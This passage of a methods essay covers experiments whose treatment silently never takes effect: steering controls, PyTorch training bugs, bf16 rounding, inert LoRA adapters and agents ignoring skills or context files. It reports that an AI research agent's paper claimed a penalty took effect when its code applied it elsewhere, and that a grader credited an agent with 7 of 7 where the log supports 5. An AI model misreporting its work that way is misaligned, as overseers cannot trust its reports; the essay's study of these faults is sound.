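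Patching with the model's own activations gives a stronger test. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave Qwen and Llama prompts containing ten worked examples with shuffled answers. They then tried to restore the right behaviour by editing activations at the last prompt token, using 64 new prompts per model. When they copied in the residual stream from a prompt with correct examples, at the chosen layer and every later one, each model preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. They defined the average gain from this patch as 100%.

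| Edit at the last prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stream at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Correct stream at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The natural difference is the typical distance between the correct and the shuffled stream at that layer. At full strength, the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as this distance. Without the first and last rows, the near-zero results in between would look the same as results from a hook that never fired. One likely reason they are near zero is that the earlier tokens still contained the shuffled examples, which later layers read. Shih and colleagues chose tasks and layers where steering worked well, so their results don't show how often it fails.

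They also tried other vectors of the same length as the function vector. In Llama, none of these had an effect above 9%. In Qwen, three vectors built from other task data had effects of 61% to 67%, more than the function vector's 54%, and a random vector reached 18%. Adding a large vector can thus change the answer even if the vector doesn't carry the intended information.

Vectors of equal length can affect a model by different amounts, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusted each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. It compared a vector meant to reduce flattery in Qwen3-14B with 960 control vectors of three kinds. The real vector moved the score by 4.23. None of the 320 fully random vectors matched it, but one in twenty of them moved the score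 by more than 2.35, over half as far.

Another 320 controls came from the same example pairs, with the two sides of each pair swapped at random. Four of these beat the real vector, and all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it. A quarter of the 320 had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, so they contained much of the intervention they were meant to leave out. If such a control does as well as the real vector, the two arms may have received similar interventions. Reversing the real vector gave −3.90, nearly the same size as its original effect but with the opposite sign.

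## Training that leaves the intended weights unchanged

Many interventions train a model instead of editing its activations, so the treated arm is a fine-tuned model and the baseline arm is the original. Such an intervention takes effect only if the intended weights change and the changed weights produce the answers. A training run can end with a falling loss curve and a saved checkpoint even if neither has happened.

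### One training step

In PyTorch, the core of a training script looks like this:

```python
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=1e-5)

for inputs, targets in data:
    loss = loss_fn(model(inputs), targets)
    loss.backward()         # computes the gradients
    optimizer.step()        # changes the weights
    optimizer.zero_grad()   # clears the gradients
```

While the model computes the loss, PyTorch records how each number depends on earlier ones. `loss.backward()` follows this record backwards and stores each weight's gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with that weight) alongside the weight. `optimizer.step()` turns the gradients into updates and adds them to the weights. Later, usually in another script, the experimenter loads the saved weights and measures the model.

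The optimizer skips a weight that has no gradient without raising an error. The loss often falls anyway, because the remaining weights can still reduce it. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, inserted faults into healthy models to evaluate a tool for testing models before training. One of the simpler checks in the comparison was whether the loss falls by 10% within 100 steps on a single batch. This check caught none of the 101 models whose gradient was cut halfway through the network, 5% of the 103 whose last layer was missing from the optimizer, and 89% of those with a learning rate of zero. A falling loss is therefore decent evidence that some weights are training, but not that the intended ones are.

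### Weights that get no gradient

Calling `.detach()` on a tensor returns the same numbers without the record of how they were computed. Programmers use it for logging and to save memory. Converting a tensor to an ordinary Python number and back also loses this record. In either case, weights used earlier in the computation get no gradient through that path.

This failure is especially hard to notice when the intervention is an extra term in the loss. Suppose a research agent adds a penalty on a layer's activations but computes it from `hidden.detach()`. The penalty raises the printed loss in the treated arm, so the two loss curves differ, but its gradient is zero and both arms train identically. One of the bugs that Gwardys reproduced from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, was of this kind. The code was supposed to train the means of a statistical model but rebuilt them from a detached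 Python number.

A training script can also freeze too many layers. To adapt an image classifier to new categories, people commonly replace its last layer, the head, and freeze the rest. If the script replaces the head and then freezes every layer, the new head stays at its random starting values. A public collection of silent training errors, released with the tool TrainCheck, includes such a case from a PyTorch forum. The user's code had frozen everything except the BatchNorm layers, which rescale activations using a few learned numbers per channel. When Gwardys reproduced the fault, only the BatchNorm parameters trained.

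Adjusting the normalisation can still lower the loss somewhat, because it changes the inputs to the random head. None of the simpler tools in the comparison detected the fault. A check that every trainable weight changes will pass, because the frozen head isn't listed as trainable. An experimenter who used this script to compare two learning rates for the head would be comparing two learning rates for BatchNorm instead. Freezing the weights before creating the head prevents the bug, because a new layer is trainable by default.

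Gradient checkpointing can prevent LoRA adapters from training. It saves memory by discarding a layer's intermediate values and recomputing them during the backward pass. In PyTorch's older version, called reentrant, a checkpointed layer's weights get gradients only if the layer's input requires a gradient. LoRA training normally freezes the embeddings, so the first layer's input doesn't require one, and neither does its output or the output of any later layer. PyTorch prints a warning, and if nothing else is trainable, `backward()` stops with an error. But if the script also trains a new head on top of the last layer, the run continues and only the head learns.

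The newer, non-reentrant version doesn't have this problem. With the older one, the usual remedy is to make the output of the embeddings require a gradient, which the Transformers library does with `enable_input_require_grads`. But this can hide another fault. PEFT, the standard library for LoRA adapters, loads a saved adapter for inference only, with its matrices frozen, unless the user sets `is_trainable=True`. A script that tries to train a model with no trainable weights normally fails at `backward()`. With the remedy in place, there is a gradient path from the loss to the output of the embeddings, so `backward()` raises no error even though no weight can change. An agent testing whether a second round of training improves an adapter would then be comparing the adapter from the first round with itself.

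### A penalty that never reaches the LSTM

The AI Scientist-v2 is a research agent built by the company Sakana AI and several universities. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), reports a negative result. Reviewers gave it scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper, so the organisers never made a final decision (Sakana AI, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, 2025).

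The paper tests whether a network handles new arithmetic expressions better if training discourages abrupt changes in its internal state. The network has three parts. An embedding table turns each character of an expression such as "7*2" into a vector. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, updates its hidden state after each vector. A final layer turns the last hidden state into a number. The paper defines *h*ₜ as the hidden state at time *t* and minimises

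*L* = *L*(main) + λ × (1/(*T* − 1)) × Σ ‖*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*ₜ‖²

where *L*(main) is the squared error of the answer, *T* is the length of the expression and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The generated code computes the penalty from embedding vectors instead of the LSTM's hidden states. In the line `hidden_states = model.embedding(expr)`, the variable holds vectors from the embedding table that the LSTM has not yet processed, despite its name. Yamada and colleagues found this in their own review of the code, and a comment in the annotated paper asks for *e*ₜ in place of *h*ₜ. They treat the mismatch mainly as an unclear description and suggest also trying the penalty on the hidden states.

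The consequence for the experiment is larger than a matter of notation. Let *E* be the embedding table, θ the weights of the LSTM and *P* the penalty. As coded, *P* depends on *E* alone, so

∂*L*/∂θ = ∂*L*(main)/∂θ + λ × ∂*P*(*E*)/∂θ = ∂*L*(main)/∂θ + 0

At every value of λ, the penalty sends no gradient to the LSTM. A short test confirms this:

```python
penalty = model.get_compositional_loss(model.embedding(expr))
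grads = torch.autograd.grad(penalty, list(model.lstm.parameters()),
                            allow_unused=True)
print([g is None for g in grads])    # True for every LSTM weight
```

The penalty does affect the LSTM indirectly, by changing the embeddings it trains on. But the network can reduce the penalty without changing any hidden state. The LSTM multiplies each embedding by a weight matrix, so if training halves every embedding and doubles that matrix, the products, hidden states and answers all stay the same while the penalty falls to a quarter of its value.

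*Compositional Regularization* reports that a larger λ lowered the penalty without improving accuracy, and concludes that the regularisation took effect but didn't help. The drop in the penalty works like a manipulation check, but the penalty measures the wrong quantity. Its drop shows that the embeddings changed but gives no information about the hidden states.

The embeddings in the treated arms did change, but no arm received the intervention in the paper's equation. The result supports only the narrower claim that pulling neighbouring embeddings together didn't help on this task. In simple expressions, a digit's neighbours are always operators, so the penalty pulls digits and operators towards each other. This may make them harder to tell apart, which could explain why accuracy sometimes fell. The intended version might also have failed, since a constant hidden state would satisfy it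 perfectly, as a reader noted on the annotated copy.

The test set also could not have shown better generalisation, because most of it overlapped with the training set. Yamada and colleagues estimate the overlap at about 57%, but it is probably much higher. The digits 1 to 9 and two operators allow only 162 expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training examples all miss a given expression is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test item should also occur in training. Dividing the number of distinct test expressions by the 200 test items would give 57%, which may be how they got that figure.

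### Optimizers that hold the wrong weights

An optimizer keeps a list of the weights it was given when the script created it. If the script replaces part of the model afterwards, the list is out of date:

```python
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=1e-4)
model.head = nn.Linear(768, 3)    # the optimizer still holds the old head
```

The new head gets a gradient at every step, but the optimizer never applies it. The loss still falls because the rest of the network adapts to the random head. Gwardys included this mistake among 20 short programs with typical silent bugs, and the single-batch loss check missed it. Another program creates its optimizer for a different copy of the model.

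With LoRA, the same mistake can stop training altogether. If the script creates the optimizer before adding the adapter, the optimizer holds only the base model's weights, which get no gradients because PEFT freezes them when it adds the adapter. The adapter's weights get gradients, but the optimizer never uses them, so no weights change. The printed loss still goes up and down because each batch is different.

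Comparing the weights before and after a short run catches most of these faults:

```python
before = {n: p.detach().clone() for n, p in model.named_parameters()}
train(model, steps=20)
changed = [n for n, p in model.named_parameters()
           if not torch.equal(p, before[n])]
```

The experimenter then compares `changed` with the list of weights meant to train. This comparison would not have exposed the fault in the AI Scientist-v2's code, because the main loss changes the LSTM in both arms. When the intervention is an extra loss term, the experimenter has to check that term's gradient separately.

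### Updates that rounding discards

A weight can have the right gradient and the right optimizer and still not change, because the computer rounds the update away. Many scripts store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits and uses half the memory of the usual 32-bit format, fp32.

Between 1/64 and 1/32, bf16 numbers are 1/8192 (about 0.000122) apart. The closest one to 0.02 is 164/8192 = 0.0200195, and its neighbours are 0.0198975 and 0.0201416. If a weight has this value and the optimizer adds 0.00001, the exact sum is 0.0200295, which rounds back to 0.0200195. The stored weight doesn't change, so the next step starts from the same value and fails in the same way. After 1,000 such steps, the weight should have grown by 0.01, about half its original value, but it is still 0.0200195. An update has to exceed half the gap, about 0.000061, to change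 this weight.

The standard remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32 and add the updates to it. Near 0.02, fp32 numbers are about 0.000000002 apart, so the copy records each update almost exactly. The script rounds the master copy to bf16 only for the computation. In the example, the rounded weight stays the same for six steps and moves to the next bf16 number on the seventh, when the master weight has gained 0.00007.

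*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) audits 12 public codebases for training vision-language-action models, which use camera images and written instructions to control robots. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stores trainable weights in bf16 without a master copy. Five of the nine use this storage mainly for LoRA adapters, with learning rates high enough for the updates to register in bf16. The other four train full weight matrices.

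Singh measured the loss of updates directly by copying the weights before every hundredth step of a run and counting how many were identical afterwards. For the SmolVLA model with all trainable weights in bf16, rounding erased 79% to 99% of the updates at the default learning rate of 0.0001, and at least 96% at a rate ten times lower. The losses were this high because most of the optimizer's updates are much smaller than the learning rate. Singh had expected little or no harm at the default rate, since rounding would erase an update as large as the learning rate for only 12% of the weights.

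Singh then trained two models with and without the fp32 copy and measured how often they completed simulated tasks.

| Model and learning rate | Most weights in bf16, no copy | With fp32 copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, default (0.0001) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, ten times lower | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, default (0.000025) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, ten times lower | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The gap for SmolVLA at its default rate shrank to 4.2 points when the robot planned its next movements more often. At the lower rates, even the models with the copy had not finished learning, so those gaps may not hold with longer training. The failure was hard to see in the loss curves. For π0.5 at the lower rate, the model without the copy had a final loss of 0.25 and succeeded in 5% of tries, while the model with it had a final loss of 0.19 and succeeded in 81%.

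These results also show how rounding can spoil an experiment about something else. An agent that compares the two learning rates for SmolVLA without the copy will find that the lower one scores 55 points worse. With the copy, the gap is 20 points. Most of the 55-point gap therefore comes from the storage format, which is the same in both arms and which a paper might not mention.

Reading the code does not always show which format a run uses. Singh first marked SmolVLA's default as safe after reading the code, but at runtime 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16. SmolVLA accepts a flag for fp32 but ignores it. Printing the `dtype` of each trainable weight just before the script creates the optimizer shows the format actually in use.

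Many weights can stay unchanged even when training works. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their base models in bf16. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, typically 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights were unchanged. After reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and trains on the rewards they earn, the share was between 36% and 92%. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives two reasons for this high share. Reinforcement learning typically uses learning rates near 0.000001, and the common Adam optimizer makes even smaller updates where a gradient's sign keeps flipping. A large unchanged share is therefore normal after reinforcement learning, but a matrix with no changes at all is worth checking.

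### Adapters that never leave their starting point

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*, to a frozen weight matrix *W*. For an input *x*, the layer computes

*y* = *Wx* + *sB*(*Ax*)

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, then *A* is 16 × 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 × 16. By default, *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros. The second term is then exactly zero for every input, and the model with the adapter is the same as the base model. This is deliberate, as it lets training begin from the base model's behaviour.

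It also makes an untrained adapter invisible in the results. If the optimizer was created before the adapter, the adapter still appears in the printed list of modules, the library still reports millions of trainable parameters, and the saved file still has the expected size, but the treated arm is the same model as the baseline. Any difference between the two arms' scores comes from the sources of noise described earlier, such as batching.

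The test is to look at *B* after training. If its largest absolute value is zero, the adapter has not trained. Looking at *A* or at the size of the whole file doesn't help, because *A* is random from the start. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*. The gradients of the two matrices are

for *B*: *s* *g*(*Ax*)ᵀ

for *A*: *s* *B*ᵀ*g* *x*ᵀ

*B* starts at zero, which makes the gradient for *A* zero, so only *B* changes in the first step. The comparison above uses 20 steps because a test that required every matrix to change after one step would wrongly report a failure. If a script sets both matrices to zero, both gradients stay at zero and the adapter never learns.

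An adapter can also be attached to fewer modules than intended. The user gives the PEFT library a list of module names, such as `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` and `o_proj` for the four matrices of an attention layer. Some models combine the first three into one matrix called `qkv_proj`. The list then matches only `o_proj`, so the adapter trains without changing the query, key or value projections. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) lists mismatched names among the defects and near misses in its pilot runs, and notes that the library raises an error only if none of the names match. The paper's training code now stops if any name is unmatched and records which modules received an adapter.

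*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) also found near-empty adapters on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It randomly sampled 40 adapters for each of several families of base models. Of those that loaded, 18% had a norm close to zero, possibly because they had hardly been trained. Another 66% were made for a different base model from the one the audit had specified. Many of these probably work well on their own base model, but an adapter made for one version of a model may load on another without an error, because the two versions often have matrices of the same shape.

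Merging several adapters can weaken them by mistake. To average *N* adapters, a program should multiply each product *BA* by 1/*N*. The code behind *Mostly Reading* (2026) at first multiplied both stored matrices by 1/*N*, which gives

(*B*/*N*)(*A*/*N*) = *BA*/*N*²

With four adapters, each had a sixteenth of its trained strength instead of a quarter. The paper lists this as one of four silent errors, each of which produced a clean result that the team was ready to report.

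### Evaluating a model without its training

Even when training has worked, the evaluation may use the wrong weights. The simplest mistake is to give the evaluation script the base model's name instead of the trained model's path. When a serving engine hosts an adapter, every request usually has to name the adapter, and requests that omit it go to the base model.

Loading saved weights can also fail silently. PyTorch's `load_state_dict` normally raises an error if the saved parameter names don't match the model's, but many scripts pass `strict=False` to allow for small differences. If the weights were saved from a compiled model, their names start with `_orig_mod.`, so none of them match the names in an uncompiled model, and that model keeps the weights it had before. The function returns lists of missing and unexpected names, which a script can check.

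Trained weights are sometimes lost when a model is saved. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) describes a codebase that added a LoRA adapter to a model and then made all the base weights trainable too. When the script saved the model, the library treated it as an adapter model and saved only the adapter, so the changes to the base weights were lost. Anyone who loads the result gets the original base weights with an adapter that was trained alongside the updated ones.

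Results can also depend on the format of the base model. *Mostly Reading* trained its adapters on a base model compressed to 4 bits, but first evaluated them merged into a bf16 version. When they were evaluated on the 4-bit base instead, one group's gain over the base model fell by 0.045. Another group's gain fell by 0.059 and was no longer clearly above zero.

A table in *Right Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026) gives an example of an adapter playing no part in a score. Wasserman and Beauchemin trained a small language model on 92 million words of French for BabyLM, a competition for models that learn from limited text. One of their tests has 1,761 pairs of sentences, and the model should assign a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in each pair. They also trained seven LoRA adapters for other language tasks and repeated the test with each.

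| Model | French sentence pairs | Score on its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.53% | – |
| Each of the seven adapters | 83.53% | 53.79% to 73.14% |
| Full fine-tuning on one task (BoolQ) | 83.36% | 66.20% |

Wasserman and Beauchemin's seven scores are identical to two decimals, which would normally suggest a fault. They explain that the base weights are unchanged and that the adapters' weights don't enter the computation that scores the sentences. The score therefore can't change, and they present this as an advantage of LoRA over full fine-tuning.

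The guarantee means that a user can remove an adapter and get the original model back, with its grammar intact. It doesn't show that the model still judges grammar equally well while an adapter is active, which is what most people would want to know about forgetting. Testing that would require scoring the sentence pairs with each adapter switched on, assuming the adapter sits in the layers that feed the scoring, as LoRA adapters usually do. The table compares seven runs of the untuned model with one tuned model.

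It also shows little about forgetting after full fine-tuning. The drop of 0.17 points, which Wasserman and Beauchemin interpret as mild forgetting, is a net loss of three pairs out of 1,761. If the two models disagreed on just 1% of pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 0.24 points, by the formula for paired tests given earlier.

### Sampling engines with old weights

In reinforcement learning, two programs usually hold copies of the same model. A trainer updates the weights, and a sampling engine such as vLLM generates the answers that earn the rewards. After each update, the training script has to send the new weights to the engine. If it never does, the engine keeps generating answers with the original weights. The trainer's weights still change, since it trains on those answers, but any score measured through the engine is the original model's score. An engine that reuses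 cached keys and values can also mix results from old and new weights unless the script clears the cache after each update.

Many training frameworks compare the probabilities that the trainer and the engine assign to the same text. This check would reveal an engine that never gets new weights, because the trainer's probabilities would drift away from the engine's. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a subtler fault that the check can't reveal. In all six open-source frameworks that Gao and Gao examined, the trainer keeps a master copy of the weights in fp32 and rounds it to bf16 for the engine. At a learning rate of 0.000001, most updates are too small to change the rounded copy. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the engine's weights changed per step, and the engine lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy.

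The standard check misses this because the trainer also computes its probabilities in bf16, from weights rounded in the same way. Gao and Gao measured an average difference of about 0.01 in log-probability per token between trainer and engine throughout training. The difference between the fp32 master and the engine grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

Another test isolated the effect on 64 logic puzzles. An engine running in fp32 went from 17% to 84% correct after one training step, while the engine with rounded weights was still at 19% after three. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that the training method doesn't work, although the master copy of the weights had already changed.

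Their remedy is to round at random. In the earlier example, an update of 0.00001 is about 8% of the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers, so the program would round up 8% of the time and otherwise leave the weight unchanged. On average, the engine's weights then equal the master's. The trainer must also compute its loss with the same randomly rounded weights. Without this second change, training collapsed in several runs. With both changes, the method was ahead by more than a point in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, within a point in six and behind in one.

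With ordinary rounding, the two copies can differ so much that the result depends on which one is evaluated. Gao and Gao found cases in which the saved fp32 master scored 12 to 50 points below the rounded copy that had generated the answers during training. An experimenter who tracks progress through the engine and then evaluates the saved checkpoint is measuring two different models.

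## Instructions and tools that a tested agent never uses

Trained weights affect every answer once a script has loaded them. A document, tool, memory or instruction has an effect only if the agent also uses it, so the experimenter has to track whether the run was assigned to the treated arm, whether the model received the intervention, and whether the agent used it.

A skill is a folder with a short description and a longer file of instructions, sometimes with scripts. The harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, at first puts only the names and descriptions of the installed skills into the model's input. It adds the full instructions only if the model outputs a request for them.

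| Event | With a skill | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The run's settings list the skill | Settings file |
| Delivery | Its name and description are in the model's input | Saved requests |
| Uptake | The agent loads the instructions and acts on them | Log of the agent's actions |

An agent may finish a task without invoking the relevant skill, as Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Roulette*, so a completed task is not evidence that the agent used the skill. An agent may also load a skill without following it. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore plan in *SkillBuffBench* to record which skills the harness offered, which the agent loaded and which it invoked, and to keep the full log of actions.

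### Messages lost before they reach the model

A chat template turns a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as "system", "user" or "tool", into the single text given to the model. Some templates don't support every role. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests whether a model flags an error more readily when the message containing it has a different role. The template of Gemma-3-12B has only two roles, user and model. It turned system messages into user messages, so two arms that should have differed were the same, and both scored 96.7%. It also dropped tool messages, so the model in that arm never received the error and scored 30.0%, the same as the baseline without the error.

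The paper attributes these results to the template and does not count them as a null effect of role. The dropped message is the more dangerous fault because it looks like a real effect. A reader who compared the tool arm with the user arm would attribute a 67-point difference to the role label, when it actually arose because one arm had no message.

A template can also remove a default prompt from the treated arm. When a request includes tools, the template of Nanbeige4.2-3B inserts a default prompt about tool use that was part of the model's training. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that the template discards this default if the experimenter supplies any system message. Adding one sentence of instructions to the treated arm would therefore also delete the default prompt from that arm, which could cancel any benefit of the sentence.

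Software that translates requests between the formats of different model providers can drop settings. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) documents translators that drop length limits, sampling settings, mid-conversation system instructions, and stop sequences (strings at which the model should stop writing). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite behaved as intended in 29 of 30 runs with its stop sequence intact, but in none after translation. Dropping `top_k`, which limits sampling to the *k* most likely tokens, made no visible difference on prompts where the limit didn't matter. An experiment comparing two values of `top_k` through a translator that drops the setting would therefore have two identical arms, and spot checks of the answers might not reveal the problem.

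Agent experiments use these translators to run one company's model in another company's harness. Lee and colleagues do so in two of their eight combinations, so an unusual result in either could come from the translation.

A logged tool call doesn't prove that the tool received what the agent sent. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) notes that software between an agent and a tool can change the call. Ordinary logs contain the agent's call and the result but not what the tool received, so if a changed call fails, a reviewer will wrongly blame the model.

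### Vercel's test of optional documentation

In January 2026, Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* described a test in which most of the treated runs apparently never used the treatment. Vercel, which develops the website framework Next.js, gave coding agents tasks that needed functions from the framework's latest version, too new to be in the models' training data.

One arm had no documentation, and another had it as an optional skill. The third arm also had the skill, and AGENTS.md, a file that many coding agents load automatically, contained explicit instructions to use it. In the fourth, AGENTS.md contained an index of the documentation instead.

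| Arm | Pass rate | Skill invoked | Passes, if there were 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | – | 10 |
| Optional skill | 53% | 44% | 10 |
| Skill with explicit instructions | 79% | 95% or more | 15 |
| Documentation index in AGENTS.md | 100% | – | 19 |

Vercel does not give the number of tasks, but 19 is the smallest number that fits all its pass rates, including the separate rates for building and testing the code. Vercel also reports that agents never invoked the optional skill in 56% of cases, which doesn't fit 19 tasks, because 10 of 19 is 53% and 11 of 19 is 58%. The 56% figure may come from repeated attempts, or from an earlier set of tasks that Vercel later revised.

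Non-use can explain why the optional skill raised the pass rate less than the explicit instructions did, but not why it produced no gain at all. The explicit instructions raised the pass rate by 26 points. If the skill helps that much whenever an agent invokes it, the dilution formula predicts a gain of 0.44 × 26, or about 11 points, for the optional skill.

Chance could explain the remaining 11 points, which amount to two tasks out of 19. The standard error of the difference is about 16 points if the two arms' errors are unrelated, or 11 if their correlation is 0.5. The 26 points, a net gain of five tasks, are uncertain too. Even if no task went the other way, two equally good arms would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

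The instructions may also have helped in their own right, because they told the agent to explore the project before invoking the skill. Wording that simply demanded the skill worked less well. On one task, it led the agent to write the right page but miss a necessary configuration change. Agents that invoked the skill unprompted may have used it in this less effective way, or mostly on tasks they would have passed anyway.

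Skills can also do harm. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) uses controlled comparisons to trace some failures to skills that agents had loaded. Vercel suspects that even an unused skill distracts the agent, because the share of tasks passing the final tests fell from 63% to 58%, but that is a difference of one task out of 19.

The 100% result is harder to attribute to chance. That arm passed nine tasks that the baseline failed and failed none that the baseline passed. If the two arms were equally good, a split this one-sided, in either direction, would occur about 0.4% of the time. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of putting documentation in context, because AGENTS.md held an 8-kilobyte index to files that the agent still had to open. It also included an instruction to rely on retrieved documents over training. Vercel doesn't report how often agents in this arm opened the files.

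Vercel was testing its own documentation and offers a command that installs the winning index, though it had expected skills to win.

Comparing results with and without the documentation would be uninformative for the best current agents. The public Next.js scoreboard now seems to have 28 tasks, and five recent agents pass all of them without the documentation, so it can't raise their scores. Older agents had room to improve, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 43% to 75%. However, the scoreboard's second column counts the tasks an agent passed without the documentation plus any extra ones it passed with it, so the rate can't go down. Fresh attempts at failed tasks could produce some gain even if the agent never opened a document.

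### How uptake changes with the number of choices

Current agents use skills more reliably than Vercel's did, at least when the choice is easy. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), agents read a skill in 93% to 100% of runs on three benchmarks.

A large library changes this. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, took 82 tasks from SkillsBench, each with its relevant skills, and installed up to 1,000 irrelevant skills alongside them. Averaged over three open-weight models, the results were:

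| | No skills | Relevant skills only | With 1,000 irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that loaded no skill | – | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| Relevant skills loaded | – | 73.6% | 27.4% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of three runs | 29.2% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The gain over the arm without skills shrank from 22.4 points to 9.4. The share of runs that loaded any skill fell from 90.7% to 48.4%, so the dilution formula predicts a gain of 22.4 × 48.4/90.7, or 12 points. Non-use can therefore explain about 10 of the 13 points lost. The calculation is rough because a task counts as solved if any of its three runs succeeds.

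When Liu and colleagues asked the same models only to pick skills from the full list, without doing the task, the models still found 73.9% of the relevant ones. Hiding the text of the irrelevant entries restored most of the skill loading on a subset of ten tasks, so the length of the list was not the main problem.

Task scores can hide a large drop in how many relevant skills an agent loads. On 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64.9% with only the relevant skills installed and 62.2% with 1,000 others added, but the share of relevant skills it loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would conclude that the larger library did almost no harm, or that the skills hardly mattered.

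Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. The pass rate rose in all 18.

### A null result with evidence of uptake

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested whether context files, such as AGENTS.md, help coding agents fix bugs and add features. These files typically describe a project's structure, tools and conventions, and the harness loads them automatically. The study also found almost no effect, but its logs make it unlikely that this was because the agents didn't use the files.

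The study tested four pairings of an agent and a model on two sets of tasks. One set had 300 tasks from popular projects without context files. The other had 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent worked without a context file and with a model-generated one. On the second set, it also worked with the developers' file, which Gloaguen and colleagues deleted from the project for the runs without a file.

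Compared with using no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files increased costs by 20% or more on average.

Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. This is imperfect evidence that agents act on the file, since projects that mention `uv` are also the ones where it is useful. The comparison between runs with and without a context file is better evidence. With the file, agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used project-specific tools more. One model spent steps finding and rereading the file, although it was already in context.

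The files reached the agents and changed what they did, but didn't help them find the right code. Agents with the files took at least as many steps before first touching a relevant file. In the ICLR abstract, Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements in the files make tasks harder. Vercel's result may differ because its documents covered functions that the models had not seen in training, whereas an agent can learn most of a project's structure by exploring it.

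A smaller study reached a similar null result, with weaker evidence that the agents used the context file. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, three times per arm. Adding the context file to the prompt changed Claude Code's pass rate from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's from 58.8% to 56.9%. In Khatri's simulation, a study of this size detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

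To check that the file was having an effect, Khatri reran two tasks that the agents had narrowly failed. The file never turned a failure into a pass, but the result would have been the same if it had never reached the agents. A change in behaviour is better evidence that an agent received the file. One project's file warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, though on only four tasks. Codex showed no such change, averaging 32 tool calls in every arm, so its null result is weaker evidence about the file.

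### Control arms that still get the treatment

Non-use weakens the treated arm. The opposite fault, in which baseline runs also get the treatment, makes the arms alike in the same way. If the treatment reaches a share *f* of the treated runs and a share *g* of the baseline runs, and its effect is *t* everywhere, then

observed effect = (*f* − *g*) × *t*

With *f* at 0.9, *g* at 0.6 and a true effect of 10 points, the experiment shows 3.

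*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, the May 2026 paper whose history switch an earlier section described, came close to this fault. Its agents improve training programs and share records of all earlier trials. Leaving that history out of the prompt, the obvious way to remove it, would have removed only a summary, because the agents could still read the record files. In a run with the history available, 57.9% of the shell commands whose contents the experimenters could parse read those files directly.

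For this reason the switch also blocks the other two channels, the tools for reading old versions and the shell commands that access the records. Another route may have stayed open, because the agents also have separate tools for reading and searching files, and the paper's definition of the ablation doesn't include blocking those.

In 200 trials, agents with the history found 16 improvements and agents blocked from it found three. The size of the difference is uncertain because each arm was run only once, but the block evidently removed something the agents relied on. If any of the history still leaked through, the measured difference is too small.

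An agent can also work out the missing information. Next.js' *test: add adoption skill evals* describes a test of documentation and skills in which the baseline agent had no bundled documents. It inspected the installed package and inferred how to carry out the change. The automatic grader gave it 7 out of 7, but the log supported only 5, so part of its good result was false.

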